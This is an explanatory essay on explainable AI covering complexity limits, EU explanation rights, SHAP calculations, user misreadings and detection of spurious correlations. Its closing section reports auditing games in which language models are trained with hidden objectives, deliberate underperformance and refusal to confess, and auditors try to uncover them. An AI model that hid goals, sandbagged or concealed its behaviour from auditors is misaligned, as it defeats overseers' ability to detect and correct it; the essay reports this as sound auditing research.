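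Changing the programming language changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for a function that takes millions of bits to describe, but it can be much larger than an explanation that a person would read. Vocabulary therefore still matters when explaining something to people. For example, "diabetic ketoacidosis" is enough for a doctor but not for most patients.

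A short program can also be hard to follow. Suppose a bank squares an applicant's account number a thousand times, keeps only the last six digits each time, and lends if the final result is above 500,000. The rule fits in one sentence, but a person has to do a thousand multiplications to predict one decision. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this work because it measures a program's length, not its running time. Conversely, a list of 5,000 unrelated prices has no short description, but anyone can look up one price in seconds.

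Suzuki and Wang make the more careful assumption that an explanation must be short to be understandable, though a short one may still not be. That is enough for an impossibility result, since an explanation too long to read can't be understandable. Rao suggests future work on measures that better match human thinking.

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) looked for a link between the size of a model and the detail its explanation needs. They had a small language model describe formulas in words, starting with the overall trend and adding detail if necessary. A second copy of the language model then tried to reconstruct each formula from the text. An explanation passed if, on 200 inputs, the results of the original and reconstructed formulas never differed by more than 2% of the data's standard deviation.

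The process succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, usually at the second of five levels of detail. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This is weak evidence about people because the reader was a language model. Mayrhuber and colleagues also defined the levels by prompt instructions instead of measuring text length, and the formulas were small, with 3 to 17 parts.

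### Explanations that don't imitate the whole model

Rao's definition excludes many things people would call explanations. If the refused borrower asks why the bank accepted a colleague on the same salary, the answer may be that the colleague has no debt and has never missed a payment. This answer is true and may be all the borrower wants to know. But it isn't a function that gives an output for every applicant, so the complexity gap doesn't apply to it.

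An explanation can also avoid errors by covering fewer cases. The earlier rule about debt and missed payments was wrong for the applicant on $90,000. A narrower rule is that the bank refuses anyone who owes at least $20,000, has missed a payment and earns less than $50,000. This rule is never wrong, because these applicants score below 10 − 6 − 4 = 0, but it doesn't cover an applicant on $90,000. It still leaves out most of the model but doesn't mislead anyone who notices its conditions. An attribution graph of a language model's output on one prompt is incomplete in a similar way. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting what share of cases a local explanation fits acceptably and marking the regions where a global explanation is unreliable.

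Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends incomplete explanations. Critics think a readable explanation should rest on a fuller one that accurately describes how the model works. Zerilli replies that people usually justify even important decisions by citing beliefs and aims. A judge may explain a lenient sentence by saying that the offender seemed remorseful and that rehabilitation was the goal, and nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity behind the decision.

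The same approach can work for machines. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks such an explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided it also tracks the system's behaviour.

An explanation still has to track the model. "The bank wants to avoid borrowers who can't repay" sounds reasonable, but it would be a bad explanation if the model relied on postcodes. Zerilli's argument reduces what the explanation has to match, from everything the model computes to the behaviour that bears on whether a decision is justified. The trade-off remains, because checking that match requires some measure of fidelity. Someone looking for a fault inside the model would need more detail.

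Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that experts often give reasons that differ from what actually guided their attention, but people trust them because their judgments have proved reliable. Approximate explanations of a model, Oh argues, can likewise support scientific knowledge if researchers test them and state their limits. For example, feature attributions from a diagnostic model might suggest that a protein is involved in a disease, which a laboratory could then check. Errors in the explanation do less harm here because the experiment doesn't rely on the model. A borrower who is refused a loan can't run such an experiment, and Oh limits the argument to accessible models used in research.

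### The legal right to an explanation

Rao applies the complexity gap to regulation and concludes that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, tolerate some error or give up explanations that people can understand. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory because it requires understandable output from high-risk systems that must also be accurate.

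The proof shows that a simple explanation of a complex model must have some error, but that error can be very small. A simple explanation can differ from a very complex model on one input in a billion, which most people would call negligible. The conclusion is more convincing as a warning to lawmakers who demand "full explainability" without specifying how much error they will accept. Rao sensibly advises setting a maximum error and a maximum complexity for each purpose, although no regulator could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity.

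EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court asked how much the company had to tell the customer.

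On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

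These requirements don't conflict with Rao's theorem. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't require a short function that imitates the whole scoring system, and it rejected a complex formula as an explanation even though a formula could have perfect fidelity. It accepted that an explanation will leave things out but required the explanation to be true. The Austrian court had found clear signs that the company's information was false, since it suggested that the customer had very good credit, while the actual assessment was that she couldn't pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if the two results did differ, the company had to explain the difference.

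The judgment also suggests that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the refused borrower, for example, that a salary of $50,000 would have been enough. That explanation is short and exact, and it helps the borrower decide what to do next. But as Günther and colleagues show, readers learn little about a complex model from a counterfactual like this unless they also know something about how the model behaves. The borrower couldn't use the salary figure to check whether the bank holds other people to the same standard.

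An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The court thought no one could verify the explanation without this information. Under the EU judgment, a company that objects that some of this material contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge could then compare a short explanation with the formula behind it, even if the customer receives only the explanation.

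## Explanation methods that are hard to compute and hard to read

A company with a complicated model usually relies on a program to work out why the model made a decision, and this can take more computing time than the company has. The customer or judge who receives the explanation then has to understand it. These are separate problems, since a computer might need years to find a short list of three features, and even an experienced data scientist can misread a SHAP chart that appears within a second.

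### Reasons that settle or reverse a decision

A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the output: as long as they keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can reverse the output if they change while the others stay the same. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give definitions that amount to the following, where f is the model, x is the applicant and S is a set of features:

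- S is a sufficient reason if f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible applicant z.
- S is a contrastive reason if f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible applicant z.

In the loan example, someone who earns $20,000 and owes $20,000 has a score of 4 − 6 = −2 before the bank counts missed payments, which can only lower it. Income and debt are therefore a sufficient reason for refusing this person. For the borrower who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed one payment, a higher income, a smaller debt or a clean payment record would each be enough to get the loan, so each feature alone is a contrastive reason. A sufficient reason for refusing this borrower must include all three features.

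### Which reasons a computer can find

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as many kinds of scheduling, for which nobody has found one.

Researchers usually want the smallest reason because they assume shorter explanations are easier to understand. The smallest contrastive reason is easy to find for a decision tree. For each endpoint with the opposite decision, a program counts the features that would have to change for the applicant to reach it, then picks the lowest count. A tree with 1,024 endpoints needs at most 1,024 counts.

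A sufficient reason has to block all of those endpoints, so for each one it must include at least one of the features that would have to change to reach it. Checking one set of features is quick, but there may be a huge number of sets to try, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree is NP-hard.

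Finding the smallest contrastive reason for a neural network's output is NP-hard. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, at the complexity level Σ₂ᵖ, because even checking one set of features requires showing that no combination of values for the other features would change the output.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. The table adds its results to those for single models. The last row assumes that features vary independently, and its entry for neural networks comes from *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025).

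| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Ensemble of either | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | Tractable | Tractable | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Tractable | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Exact SHAP scores for a decision | Hard | Tractable | Hard | Hard |

The difficulty remains even when the models in an ensemble are small, and two linear models are enough to cause it. But several tasks become tractable if an ensemble has only a few trees. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have at most a million combinations of endpoints, which a program can check one by one. A hundred such trees have up to 10²⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check this way.

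Surprisingly, a local sufficient reason can be harder to find when it only has to preserve the output with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Under the strict definition, a program explaining a tree can start with all the features and drop them one at a time as long as the rest are sufficient. The result may not be the shortest reason, but every feature in it is needed.

Dropping features one at a time can fail when the reasons are probabilistic, because fixing one more feature can make the output less certain. Suppose a bank refuses 80% of all applicants but only 30% of those who earn as much as the borrower. Fixing the borrower's income then lowers the probability of refusal from 80% to 30%. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that such drops can't happen on average over all applicants. The method therefore always works for global reasons based on a dataset, even when the model is a neural network.

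Small local reasons remain hard to compute for networks and ensembles. Unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a local reason within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. The refused borrower needs a local reason. A regulator can use a global reason to see which features usually settle the bank's decisions, but those features may not settle the borrower's case.

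### A SHAP score by hand

SHAP scores are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In its simplest form, SHAP compares the borrower with a reference applicant. A program replaces the reference values with the borrower's values one feature at a time and records how the output changes. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of replacement.

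Suppose the reference applicant earns $45,000, owes nothing and has never missed a payment. The table shows the bank's decision for every combination of the two applicants' details, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

| Values taken from the borrower | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 |
| Income | 8 | 1 |
| Debt | 3 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 5 | 1 |
| Income and debt | 2 | 1 |
| Income and missed payment | 4 | 1 |
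| Debt and missed payment | −1 | 0 |
| All three | −2 | 0 |

The score for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the decision when the features in S have the borrower's values. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two.

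Adding debt changes nothing when S is empty or contains only income. It turns a loan into a refusal when S contains the missed payment, with or without income. The score for debt is therefore −1/6 − 1/3 = −1/2. The missed payment also gets −1/2 and income gets 0. The scores add up to −1, the difference between the borrower's refusal and the reference applicant's loan.

The result depends on the reference applicant. If that applicant earns $50,000, debt and the missed payment together only bring the points down to zero, which is still enough for a loan. All three features are needed to cause a refusal, so each gets −1/3. Income, which was irrelevant before, now matters as much as debt, even though the borrower and the model are the same.

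The scores also depend on whether they explain the decision or the points behind it. For the points, comparing the borrower with the reference borrower, who earns $45,000, gives −1 for income, −6 for debt and −4 for the missed payment. Multiplying the borrower's income by its weight gave +8, because that calculation implicitly compares the borrower with someone who earns nothing. Both income figures are correct, even though only the second counts in the borrower's favour.

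SHAP usually averages over many reference cases, so it compares each prediction with the average prediction. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that a waterfall plot shows this by stacking the bars end to end, from the average to the prediction. A negative bar therefore means "lower than the comparison", which isn't the same as "bad".

Each additional feature doubles the number of mixtures, and so the computing time. Three features give 2³ = 8 mixtures, and thirty give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At a million model runs a second, computing all of those would take about 18 minutes with one reference applicant and about 12 days with a thousand.

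### What shortcuts do to the numbers

This calculation is unnecessary for some models. For the bank's points, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between the borrower's value and the reference value. This formula fails for the yes-or-no decision because of the cut-off, which is why the table of hard problems includes SHAP scores for linear classifiers. Marzouk and colleagues similarly found that exact scores for tree ensembles are tractable, under the usual ways of filling in missing features, when the ensemble adds up numbers but not when it classifies by voting. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a single reference case.

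When exact computation would take too long, a program can sample orders at random. In the example with the reference on $45,000, debt causes the refusal in half of the orders and the missed payment causes it in the other half. A program that tries ten random orders finds an even split only about a quarter of the time. In the other runs, one of the two equally important features gets a longer bar, and in about a third of all runs the split is at least seven to three. Running the program again could reverse the ranking. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

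KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, has no formal guarantee of accuracy, according to Marzouk and colleagues. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) lists the lack of uncertainty estimates among the limitations of both SHAP and LIME. Without a margin of error on the chart, a reader can't tell whether the difference between two bars is due to chance.

TreeSHAP, a method for tree models, avoids sampling but still needs a way to fill in missing features. Like KernelSHAP, it typically takes values from other people in the data, even if those values don't fit the applicant's remaining features. This can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years' work experience. A variant called conditional SHAP takes values only from people who match the applicant on the features that aren't missing. However, it can give points to a feature the model never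 uses, and computing it with a real dataset is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

LIME takes a different shortcut by giving the most influence to the altered copies closest to the case when it fits its weighted sum, as *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes. The definition of "close" can determine the explanation. If the copies differ from the borrower by at most $1,000 in income and debt, the bank refuses all of them, so a linear model fitted to the decisions gives every feature a weight of zero. With a wider range, some copies get loans and the weights are no longer all zero.

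### What data scientists think the charts mean

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use explanation charts to find problems. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a printed tutorial, one of two tools, and a model that predicted income from US census data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which shows how it works with a separate curve for each feature.

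The researchers had planted six problems in the data. For example, they had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four people questioned this. One participant who saw the peak said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, people found 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

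The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, again using the two tools. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction. Another 16.4% were partly right, 23.4% just repeated the axis title and 54.6% didn't understand it. Many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data.

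SHAP scores for a classifier are hard to read partly because they are often in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Bars of the same length on a SHAP plot can therefore represent very different changes in probability. A bar of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises a probability of 95% only to 98%.

The 5.6% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since people can use a thermometer without being able to define temperature. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty separating a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. The responses to manipulated charts are more worrying. About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were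 not significantly less willing to deploy it or significantly more likely to express suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use.

People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding. The two tools explained different models, but the models were about equally accurate.

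Some confusion comes from chart design. A beeswarm plot shows the SHAP scores for a whole dataset, with one dot per case. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that these plots often use red and blue for high and low feature values, while other SHAP charts use the same colours for positive and negative effects. On a beeswarm plot, a red dot for debt could mean a large debt that lowered the model's output.

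Misreadings can also affect decisions outside the technical team. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model "useful" based entirely on its list of important features. The managers may have learned only that the list matched their expectations.

Researchers make a related mistake when they treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a growing trend in business research. Wang and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some got the direction or relative strength of effects wrong even when the model predicted well. They suggest checking whether several equally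 accurate models lead to the same explanation.

### What other readers infer

Members of the public often understand what a chart shows but also infer things it doesn't show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could use SHAP bars to rank the features, but four also treated a bar's sign as advice about which way to change the feature. One said that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

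The loan example shows why this doesn't work. Compared with the reference borrower, who earns $45,000, the borrower has negative bars for both income and debt, but should raise income and lower debt. Common sense prevents the mistake here, but it would help less with an unfamiliar feature.

Other kinds of explanation led to similar errors. Seven of the nine people assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones, although it only identifies a small change that would be enough to change the outcome. All nine used the steepness or shape of a curve to judge how much a feature had contributed to the current score. Showing them all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these beliefs, and some people treated agreement between the charts as confirmation.

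Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each answered ten questions. Six couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only SHAP bars and a short note got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. A second group had practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question couldn't be answered from the bars and offered an explanation that did contain the answer. This group got 80.4% of the answerable questions right and recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable ones.

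The chatbot may have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which alone would raise the second figure. But if people had chosen it indiscriminately, the first figure would have fallen, and it rose instead. The chatbot group also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may explain some of the benefit.

The design of a chart affects understanding even when the numbers are the same. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested six explanation displays on 438 people, most of them not experts. The researchers standardised the order and size of the feature contributions to focus the comparison on presentation. LIME's display had the highest average comprehension score, 41.2, followed by two SHAP displays with 39.7 and 38.7. Anchors, which presents if-then rules, scored 23.0. The test favoured the bar charts because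 its questions were about which features pushed the model toward its decision, which Anchors doesn't show directly. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to their scores.

Predicting a new case from a local explanation is harder. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), more than three-quarters of 46 participants said that LIME or SHAP hadn't given them enough information to make such a prediction. They were right to be cautious, because a local explanation concerns one output.

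Simpler methods may suit readers better. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports that the general public and medical students preferred Occlusion-1 to SHAP. Occlusion-1 removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output, so 30 features take 31 model runs instead of a billion. But if either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, removing one doesn't change the output, so both score zero. The study had no text version of SHAP, partly because it wasn't obvious how to write a comprehensible one.

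Experts in other fields can also find these explanations hard to read. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what EU data protection law requires of explanations, one expert called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me" and two thought such explanations could mislead. Clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) rated charts of symptoms with written summaries higher than standard SHAP charts of individual words. The ratings don't show whether the experts understood the new format correctly.

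### Does worst-case hardness matter?

Hardness results describe how computing time grows in the worst case, but many real models are small. The credit model in Xuan and colleagues' study had six features, so a program looking for a sufficient reason would have only 64 sets to check. Larger models may also be easier than the worst case. Even if finding the shortest reason is NP-hard, a program could still find it for most applicants in a few seconds.

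A program that stops early cannot guarantee the shortest reason, so a refused borrower might get one with two unnecessary features, which is a minor problem. Calling a reason sufficient without being able to check it would be worse, because the borrower could rely on a false statement. For a decision tree, a program can quickly check sufficiency and drop unnecessary features, so a bank could give a correct reason without proving that it is the shortest.

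Computational hardness is also a poor measure of how hard a model is to read. Bassan, Amir and colleagues use "computational interpretability" to mean that a program can produce explanations efficiently, and they distinguish this from human understanding. A person can easily check an applicant against two points formulas, but an ensemble of two linear models is already computationally hard to explain. A program can efficiently compute SHAP scores for a decision tree with thousands of endpoints, although few people could understand the whole tree.

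### Models built to be readable

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that developers should build readable models instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. The reader then sees the actual calculation. They also reject the idea that readable models must be less accurate. For example, they report that COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending and may require more than 130 variables, seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree.

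Finding a small, accurate model can be computationally hard. Using such a model moves much of the computation from explanation to training, which seems to suit a bank. The bank trains the model once and can wait overnight for the result, but it may need explanations for thousands of applicants.

Some explanations of a readable model are still hard to compute. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied generalized additive models. The smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons are tractable to compute if each feature has only a few possible values, or if the curves are smooth. They become hard to compute for continuous features if neural networks or boosted trees produce the curves. The additive model in Kaur and colleagues' study used boosted trees, yet people read it more accurately than they read SHAP explanations.

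Readable models don't prevent misreadings either. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of decision trees and logistic regression, a simple weighted model. When the explanation was a chart of feature importance, 68% correctly judged a statement about what it showed. Far fewer recognised that the chart didn't show whether a higher value of a feature, such as body mass index, would raise the predicted risk of disease. Across the study's four kinds of explanation, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

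## When the problem itself is not fully specified

The tasks in the experiments described so far had right answers. Researchers could check whether a participant's prediction matched the model's output, or whether a SHAP chart contained the answer to a question. Outside an experiment, people often want an explanation because nobody has managed to write down everything the model is supposed to do. They may not know which mistake they are looking for, or exactly what to ask.

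Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that not every system needs an explanation. A program that places adverts doesn't need one because its mistakes do little harm. Mistakes in aircraft collision avoidance could kill people, but engineers have studied and tested those systems so thoroughly that people trust them even though they aren't perfect. In other cases, they argue, the need for an explanation comes from incompleteness, a gap in the formal statement of the problem.

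### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Incompleteness is different from measurable uncertainty. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, sensors locate a missile only roughly, but engineers can calculate the uncertainty and allow for it. Similarly, a bank with few past borrowers can put a margin of error on its estimated default rate, and the margin shrinks as more loans end. But suppose the bank also wants to lend fairly and can't say exactly what fairness requires. The margin of error doesn't account for unfair lending, and records of another million loans wouldn't make the lending fairer.

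Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five cases of incompleteness. One is scientific research, where the goal is knowledge. Nobody can fully specify what knowledge is, so the best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.

Safety is not fully specified because engineers have no complete list of the ways a system can fail. They can check whether particular sensor readings make a self-driving car leave the road by 10 centimetres, but they can't list every situation that safe urban driving covers.

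Fairness may be too abstract to encode. A bank can protect particular groups and still miss a bias it never considered. This happened with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Nobody meant to give them a gender bias, but it was in the training text, and people noticed it only afterwards.

A mismatched objective is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. For instance, developers might optimize a clinical system for the lowest cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drug.

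Finally, two goals can compete, such as privacy and accurate prediction. Even if both are precisely defined, the problem doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. An explanation can help a bank see how much a privacy rule reduces accuracy, but the bank still has to decide whether the reduction is acceptable.

In all five cases, an explanation can only make the gap visible. Somebody still has to notice it and decide what to do.

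### The asthma pattern

The best-known example is the pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but the asthma pattern appeared in the if-then rules that another program learned from the same data.

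The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same asthma pattern and might have learned other dangerous patterns that no one could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalized additive model on pneumonia data. The asthma pattern was visible in that model too, and an expert could correct it.

A margin of error wouldn't have exposed the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. Asthmatic patients would die at a rate of 20% under ordinary care, but hospitals send them straight to intensive care, where only 5% die. The records contain the 5%, so a model trained on them correctly predicts 5%, and more records make this estimate more precise. But the hospital needs to know who would be in danger without intensive care, and the records contain little information about that. The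 model's objective was mismatched with this need, and testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed its accuracy.

The rule made the gap unusually easy to recognise because it was short, named a disease, and contradicted what doctors already knew.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help readers detect a fault they have no reason to suspect. They trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal. One task was to sort X-rays of hands into five stages of development. The researchers added a hospital's tag, "MGH", to the training images from the stage before puberty, so a model could recognise that stage by the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, the signal was a pair of vertical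 stripes or a blurred background. They used the same signals on X-rays of knees with arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if adding it moved more than 85% of the images into the class associated with the signal, and as normal if no signal moved more than 10%.

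The study covered three kinds of explanation. Heat maps are feature attributions that give each pixel of an image a score. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept, such as "wrist", that the user defines by collecting example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations in three ways. For heat maps, each comparison gives a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the range of scores for four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays.

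| Measure | What it compares | Better score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal models' maps of images without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal models' maps of images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

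A heat map can give useful evidence to someone who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image. The maps are much worse at showing that a model relies on blur. They also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag for normal models that ignored it, so a bright patch over the tag does not prove that a model relies on it.

The cause-for-concern measure represents a reader who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps don't warn this reader about the tag. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the faulty model's maps did look different. The difference may still be useless in practice, because a reader usually has no normal copy of the model to compare it with, and two normal models might differ just as much.

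Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only six medically relevant parts of the hand and wrist, the results for the faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. A radiologist who chose sensible medical concepts would therefore have had no hint of the tag. A variant proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images.

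Training-point ranking has a similar weakness. When a faulty model is given a tagged X-ray, many of the most influential training images also have tags. But the user discovers this only if they pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the images have in common.

### Two hundred people and a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told one group about possible irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

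| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people who didn't know what to look for to clearly reject the faulty model. Their median rating fell from 4 without an explanation to 3 with one, so explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Training-point ranking produced the same rating for normal models, which suggests that it made people generally cautious more than it helped them detect the fault.

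Among people who knew about the signal, only those using concept activation rejected the faulty model, and only when the signal was visible. This makes sense because concept activation scores the tag itself, while a heat map leaves the user to decide whether a bright patch matters. But the researchers could include the tag only because they already knew about it.

### Information that readers can't see

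Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these results understate how much information explanations contain. They also criticise the similarity measures for using different units for different kinds of explanation and lacking a clear baseline. When they tested the measures on artificial heat maps of pure noise, the cause-for-concern score was 0.996, almost the same as the 0.991 for ideal maps that highlighted exactly the right places.

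Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier, which sees one explanation and decides whether it came from a faulty or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of explanations it classifies correctly, so guessing scores about 50%. For each irrelevant signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

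When it used heat maps, the classifier was right about 99% to 100% of the time on pictures of three-dimensional shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes. Across the two datasets, it scored 68% to 89% with influential training images and 57% to 74% with concepts.

The classifier could even use heat maps of images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. With such maps of three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the maps that a person could have used.

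This is good evidence that explanations can contain traces of a fault that people miss, but weaker evidence that anyone could find an unknown fault this way. The classifier learned from 70 correctly labelled models with the same fault, so whoever trained it already knew about the fault. A hospital with one suspicious model has no such collection. Its staff couldn't use the information in the heat map, so the map would be no more transparent to them than before.

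### Searching language models for a hidden objective

Researchers have since turned this kind of search into an auditing game, in which one team trains a language model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes one such model, whose hidden motivation caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors can spot one of these behaviours fairly easily, but they have to work out the common cause.

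*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier games with human auditors. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the training process. In another, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only exchange text with the models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

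Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so developers have started to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most important tools were those for searching the training data by meaning and inspecting the model's internal activity. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other games.

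Sheshadri and colleagues tested more varied targets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

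The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did best, succeeding in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs, with tools in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the answers. Giving the agent the same techniques without this help made no difference, partly because it rarely used them well. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activity helped with some targets but lowered the success rate with the most resistant ones.

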